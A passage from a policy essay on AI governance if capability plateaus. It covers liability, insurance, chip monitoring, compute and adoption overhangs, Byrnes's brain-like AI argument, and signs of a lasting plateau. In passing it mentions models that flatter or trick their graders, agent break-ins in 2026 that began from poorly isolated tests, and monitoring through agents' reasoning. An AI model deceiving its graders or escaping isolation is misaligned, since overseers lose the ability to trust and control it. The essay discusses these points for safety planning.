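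| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independent assessors and auditors | Become more useful as assessors gain experience |
| Illinois employment law | Use of AI by employers | Covers more decisions as adoption grows |
| White House accord | The companies' willingness | Could fade without anyone repealing it |

### Liability and insurance

Courts can act without new laws or public attention, because an injured person has a reason to sue even when politicians have moved on. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. A few rulings like this could show businesses more clearly than a general statute who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake.

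A plateau would also make it harder for companies to argue that they couldn't have known about a defect. Under a new EU directive on defective products, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, a company can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence gets weaker each year that researchers study the same model and publish its faults.

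But case law develops slowly, and companies can limit it by settling. When Google and Character.AI settled with Megan Garcia and other families, they avoided a verdict that might have guided later cases. Victims of misuse may have nobody to sue if the attacker is anonymous and used an open-weight model. American lawmakers are discussing the CLAIM Act, a draft bill that would make developers liable when their AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. The bill would help victims of rogue agents most, and it would still be relevant if AI capability plateaued.

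Liability insurance could encourage safer practice, since an insurer can charge less to a company that checks its AI agents' work. Some insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

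Insurers lacked a long record of claims, and a plateau would give them one. After five years with similar models, they could probably set a fair price for insuring an agent that occasionally sends a wrong refund. They would still struggle with failures that hit every customer at once. An insurer of the 1,000 hospitals in the earlier example might collect premiums for decades and then receive 1,000 claims in the same week. Insurers might therefore cover ordinary mistakes and keep excluding widespread ones.

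Governments have dealt with a similar gap in insurance before. After the September 2001 attacks, American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses so that they would offer it again. A government that shared AI losses could demand safety measures in return, but without that condition it would mostly be paying companies to take risks.

### Resilience or an off switch

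Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, want governments to concentrate on making society better able to withstand whatever harm AI causes, for example by strengthening computer security, collecting evidence about failures and training officials who understand the technology. They oppose trying to restrict powerful models to a few organizations, partly because if society relied on a few heavily protected systems, a failure in one would be harder to contain.

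The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, wants governments to build the capacity to halt AI development if they choose to. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this an "Off Switch". Governments would know where the advanced chips are, be able to check what large data centres are doing, and have international agreements that let them verify one another's compliance. Barnett's later version would make a halt less disruptive by letting people keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

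On a plateau, resilience would look like the better investment, because the harm would come from existing models in wide use. Chip monitoring doesn't help with a bored reviewer or a hospital that can't turn off its AI system. The off switch is insurance against what follows the plateau, especially if progress resumed suddenly, but governments would find it hard to justify after several quiet years.

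A monitoring system would also become harder to build. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 chips to train. If the computing power needed for the same capability fell to a third each year, then after five years somebody could train an equally capable model in the same time on about 41 chips of the same kind, if memory and other limits allowed. Inspectors can find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they would struggle to find every room with 41. Monitoring would remain useful if the next advance still needed a huge data centre, but nobody can know beforehand whether it will.

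The two programmes conflict most directly over who should have chips and models. Barnett would discourage sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres. This would make chips easier to track, but it would make many organisations depend on the same suppliers. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use than to defend against. Their objection is strongest for much more capable future models. The biology trial described earlier suggests that defenders may have more time if models stay below human level.

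### Rules for either future

Governments can act before this argument is settled. Barnett recommends mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and possibly outside audits, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want better evidence about failures. Xavier argues that public bodies should choose arrangements that work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates.

| Measure | If progress stays fast | If capability stalls |
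|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Reveal new kinds of failure early | Show how often known faults do harm |
| Permanent technical staff in government | Can test each new model | Keep their expertise when attention fades |
| Yearly drills without AI in essential services | Limit the damage from a badly tested model | Reveal growing dependence |
| Reviews at fixed dates | Catch rules that have gone out of date | Continue when no new model triggers them |
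| Tracking of advanced chips | Keeps a halt possible | Loses value as training gets cheaper |
| A fixed computing threshold alone | Covers the leading models | Misses more equally capable models each year |

The first four are useful in both cases and fairly cheap. Chip tracking costs more and may not prove useful, but it would be much harder to start after the chips had spread.

Timing matters as much as the choice of measure. If Leicht is right, lawmakers should pass such rules while people are paying attention and write them to keep working afterwards. Xavier suggests requirements that take effect automatically, such as an independent review after a certain type of incident. Congress could also fund a testing agency for ten years instead of one. The agency would then stay funded through years of low political attention, and its staff would already know the models if something went wrong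 in the eighth year.

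## How a plateau could end

Progress could resume if investors returned, a government lifted a limit, or somebody found a missing idea. It might then go faster than before, because chips would have become cheaper during the stall and businesses would have connected more of their work to AI. A new model could take advantage of both at once. People call this stored-up potential an overhang.

### How much computing power would build up

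If the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of *h* each year, and nobody uses the gain to train better models, a dollar buys *h*^*n* times as much after *n* years. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Five years of growth at 49% would multiply performance per dollar by 7.3, with a range of 4.7 to 12.6 across the interval. Leicht illustrates the danger by imagining that today's language models had arrived when computing was 100 times as cost-efficient. A 100-fold gain would take about eleven and a half years at 49% a year.

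The amount of computing a dollar buys grows unevenly. It rose by an average of 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips came into wide use. After a two-year plateau, a dollar could therefore buy 1.1 times or four times as much computing as it did at the start.

The number of chips already installed matters too, because their owners can start a training run without waiting for new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so about 60% of the computing power in use comes from chips less than a year old. The table starts from these figures and assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, a rate that SpaceDaily attributes to a study by Meta.

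| How the plateau arises | Yearly spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment slump, and chips stop improving | Falls by 90% | Flat | 0.9 times the original |
| Investment slump | Falls by 90% | Up 49% a year | 1.7 times |
| Missing idea | Stays the same | Up 49% a year | 11 times |
| Deliberate ceiling | Stays the same | Up 49% a year | 11 times |

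A slump could shrink the stock of chips much further if they wear out sooner. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, which would leave almost none of the original chips. But the blogger Goedecke notes that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020 to 2024.

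Developers have the same number of chips in the last two rows, but they could use them at different speeds. If the plateau came from a missing idea, the chips would be busy serving customers, and nobody would know what to train on them. Under a deliberate ceiling, developers would have the next model planned and could start training it the day the limit ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a government could avoid a sudden start by raising the limit gradually. It also says a very large training run would probably go better if the developer had done a smaller one the year before, and doing the smaller run first would slow even a developer with plenty of chips.

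Stored hardware alone couldn't return AI to its earlier trend. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by 3,125. An elevenfold increase in computing power would equal only about a year and a half of that growth. Developers could still make that increase all at once, which would leave regulators and safety researchers little time to react.

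### A new model with the old one's permissions

Leicht also warns of an adoption overhang. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, few people depended on language models or gave them important data, so outages and leaks did little harm. After a plateau, a new model would take over the connections to email, payment systems and patient records that companies had built for the old one. Replacing one model with another can be as simple as changing a name in a program's settings.

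Suppose a new model makes an unfamiliar error once in 10,000 tasks. In the earlier example, companies give AI 10 million tasks a month at the start of a plateau and 50 million four years later. If companies are cautious at the start and move a tenth of their tasks to a new model in its first month, the error happens 100 times before anyone has studied it. If four years later they trust AI enough to move half their tasks at once, it happens 2,500 times.

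Users would also be looking for the wrong mistakes. By then, reviewers would know where the old model tended to fail, and automatic checks would catch many of those failures. The new model could be better on average but still fail in ways that reviewers didn't expect and the checks didn't cover. Fixed restrictions, such as a maximum refund, would still work. A company could also give the new model its permissions one at a time, though it would lose some of the benefit of switching early.

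Two competing explanations for AI's slow spread both suggest that it would spread faster after a plateau. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* blames missing abilities, so a system that had those abilities would spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor blame institutions. They argue that each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, according to the summary in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Much of that waiting would be over by the end of a plateau.

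### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have advanced rapidly after interruptions. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress found no good example of a technology that followed a steady trend, paused because of an outside cause, and then rapidly returned to the trend.

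The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom remove a restriction completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced it a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back. And if the banned technology was a major source of demand for its main input, as AI is for advanced chips, the input may stop improving too.

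Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would make reactors about ten times cheaper to build, as they were in the 1960s. Reactors would be a million times cheaper if costs had kept falling as they did in that decade, but supporters don't expect to catch up fully with that trend either.

The search is good evidence against expecting a large jump after a government lifts a ban, but much weaker evidence about a stall caused by a missing idea, because AI Impacts deliberately left out pauses with technical causes. One of these pauses, in optical fibre, produced the graph that looked most like an overhang. Optical fibre improved steadily, stalled because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once, and then caught up with its old trend. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design neared its limits and sped up when physicists invented a new one. Even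 so, sudden jumps are uncommon across technologies, and the ones on record followed accelerating growth more often than a pause.

### Byrnes's different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, focuses less on stored-up chips than on what kind of system would end the plateau. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he predicts that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, will never radically change the world. He is annoyed when people treat this view as a reason to stop worrying. If he is right, the danger will come later and from a different kind of system, and he sees no reason to expect that system to be safer.

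In June 2026 Byrnes added that he regretted the word "plateau". Chess programs improve with every version, but they will never take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some tasks while remaining bad at others that matter more. Automatic checking might produce this kind of partial plateau.

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) explains what Byrnes expects instead:

1. The human brain proves that there is a way of learning that can invent science and run companies. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, so this method is probably fairly simple.
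2. Language models don't have it. They get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but leaves no clear way to go far beyond what people already know.
3. A brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself, so it would be unimpressive for most of its development. Once it could reach human understanding, going further would take little extra work.
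4. The step from the first impressive results to superintelligence might therefore take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. Training might need little more than one gaming graphics card.

In the AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, millions of person-years of research separate the same two points. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he says nobody knows.

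On this view, a plateau could end with almost no warning. Scores for language models would stay flat while the new method was still an obscure research topic with a few toy demonstrations. Tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they knew how, so watching the largest data centres would help only slightly. The chips that companies had bought for language models could run hundreds of millions of copies, a far larger overhang than an 11-fold increase in computing power.

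Byrnes also thinks a pause on very large training runs could bring the new method sooner, because researchers would put more effort into better algorithms. AI Impacts doubts that developers can shift effort from large training runs to algorithms so easily.

### Would the new kind arrive so suddenly?

In a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter argues that a new method would not end the plateau suddenly. Developers would first build a weaker version and could combine it with language models, so its early gains might continue existing trends. The first useful versions would also use computing power inefficiently. The commenter therefore expects someone with a much larger cluster to automate a large part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

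The commenter thinks a simple method can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers took years to get them to work this well. Programs also took many years to go from ordinary to superhuman play at chess and Go. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, would have needed a 30- to 300-fold increase in computation to go from a skilled amateur's level to far beyond the best human.

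The point about inefficient early versions is persuasive, but a plateau would weaken it. The commenter concedes that developers could scale up faster if the data centres for language models still existed. With 11 times the computing power already available, they would need only another 2.7-fold increase to close a 30-fold gap. A 300-fold gap would still require a 27-fold increase, which would take much longer.

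Evidence from 2026 has weakened another part of Byrnes's argument. He expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to programming software. METR guesses that most of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from AI, which would make the models much more useful than ordinary software, even though they mainly assisted human researchers. Language models now seem more likely to help substantially in finding a new way for machines to learn, although that is a different problem, with no automatic check for whether a research direction is promising. If they do help, a large developer might find the new method first, and outside evaluators would at least know which companies to examine.

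Byrnes may therefore be wrong about the speed, but that wouldn't undermine his more basic point that a plateau in language models is weak evidence about the safety of whatever comes next.

### Which safety work would carry over?

If progress resumed because investors came back or a government lifted a limit, the next models would probably resemble the old ones, and most safety work would carry over. A new kind of system would make some of that work obsolete. Leicht names interpretability and training on human feedback as examples that might not transfer.

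Interpretability researchers try to explain how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. A detailed explanation of one model is of little use for a system with a different structure. The techniques used to produce that explanation might still work on another large neural network, but researchers would have to adapt them.

Training on human feedback also depends on the current kind of model. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to give highly rated ones. This works partly because the model has already picked up human habits from text, and a system that didn't learn by imitation would lack them. Researchers could still use what they had learned about how models flatter or trick their graders.

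Many evaluations, such as a test of whether a system can break into a simulated network, would work on any system that can use a computer. But the results might soon be out of date. Today's models learn very little after training, so one that fails a test will usually fail it again until somebody changes the model or its scaffolding. As Byrnes points out, a system that kept learning could fail a test and work out the answer later.

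Security measures would transfer better, because backups, updated software and limits on what an account can change don't depend on how an attacker's model learned. A much more capable attacker might still get past them. Byrnes wants safe procedures for testing AI in isolation to be ready before the new method looks important. Developers already need to improve how they isolate tests, since several of the 2026 break-ins began with tests that should have been isolated but weren't.

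Only some existing monitoring methods would work on a new kind of AI system. Investigators learned much about the attack on Hugging Face from the agents' written reasoning, but a new system might not reason in words. Records of the files an agent opened and the messages it sent would be useful with any agent. Inspectors watching large data centres could catch the inefficient early versions that the commenter expects, but they would miss a system trained on a few chips.

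Of the possible preparations, institutions depend least on the kind of model. A system for reporting incidents, permanent technical staff and yearly drills without AI would remain useful unless a law limited them to language models or large training runs. Byrnes is still pessimistic about regulation because he doesn't think governments can control research that consists of small experiments and published papers. He also worries that campaigns against language models could help researchers who are trying to replace them with something more powerful, since those researchers can present themselves as allies of the campaigners.

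### Time gained and attention lost

A plateau would give safety researchers more years, but they might have less money and political support each year. Suppose effort falls to a fraction *e* of its earlier level, and a share *t* of the work carries over to the next dangerous system. A plateau of *n* years then provides *n* × *e* × *t* years' worth of useful work.

Five years of work at half the earlier effort would equal two years at full effort if 80% of it carried over to the next dangerous system, but only nine months if 30% did. Without a plateau, that system would arrive after one year of full effort, and all of the work would apply to it. On these invented figures, the plateau helps only if more than 40% of the work carries over.

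AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable shortly before very dangerous systems appear, when researchers can study something close to them. If progress resumed with the same kind of model, every year of the plateau could be that valuable. But if Byrnes is right, safety researchers might spend the whole plateau studying the wrong kind of system. Growing dependence on AI would also make any mistake more harmful once progress restarted.

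A plateau would probably be worth having, even if it received less attention, if the same kind of model followed it. If a new kind followed, the outcome would depend on how people had used the time. A funder who can't tell which will happen should pay for more security, incident reporting and isolated testing than one who is sure that language models will start improving again.

### Telling a lull from a lasting plateau

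People inside an industry can be slow to notice that a plateau has begun. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a story about Boeing in the mid-1960s. After years of ever faster airliners, the company concentrated on a supersonic one and treated the 747 as a secondary project, but passengers ended up flying on the 747.

Measurements would be more useful than the industry's expectations. The table lists some that could distinguish a lull from a plateau likely to last. Its thresholds are rough judgements, since nobody has observed either in frontier AI.

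| What to measure | Suggests a lasting plateau | Suggests a lull |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on a general capability index from a training run at least five times larger than the last | Almost none, at several developers | Clear gains, or nobody has paid for such a run |
| Yearly rise in the best score on Epoch AI's index | Under 3 points for three years | A gap of less than a year |
| Scores of unreleased models, measured by outside evaluators | As flat as those of public models | Well above those of public models |
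| Scores of successive models on the same open-ended tasks | Flat | Rising, even if benchmark scores are flat |
| Computing power sold each quarter, and large data centres under construction | Both fall for several years | Both keep growing |
| Errors on the hundredth task of one kind compared with the first, without retraining | No change | A steady fall |
| Results of new learning methods compared with language models that used the same computation | No better | Better, and improving faster with scale |

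A larger training run would be the most informative test of whether a technical limit or a shortage of money is causing the plateau. If several developers made such runs and gained nothing, more investment in the same method probably wouldn't end the plateau. If nobody could afford one, progress might resume as soon as somebody could.

A slow year or two on the index wouldn't rule out faster progress later, because a new method can more than double the pace. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Data centre construction is an earlier sign, because a site that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. But it is ambiguous, since companies might be building only to serve more customers.

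Many people consider learning on the job the main ability AI lacks, so progress on it could be a sign that a plateau is ending. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that wouldn't be solved within a few years, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, but Amodei was more optimistic. An employer could test for it by giving an agent the same kind of work for six months and counting its errors each week. A fall in errors would be evidence of learning only if nobody had changed the model or rewritten its instructions during that time.

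The last row of the table would also help settle the disagreement between Byrnes and the commenter. The commenter expects to see weak, expensive versions of a new method well before a dangerous one. Byrnes thinks the method would look unimportant until two years or less before superintelligence, and that a single training run might take it from weak to superintelligent. Regular small-scale comparisons of new methods would cost little compared with a frontier training run, but they would have to include methods that most of the industry was ignoring.
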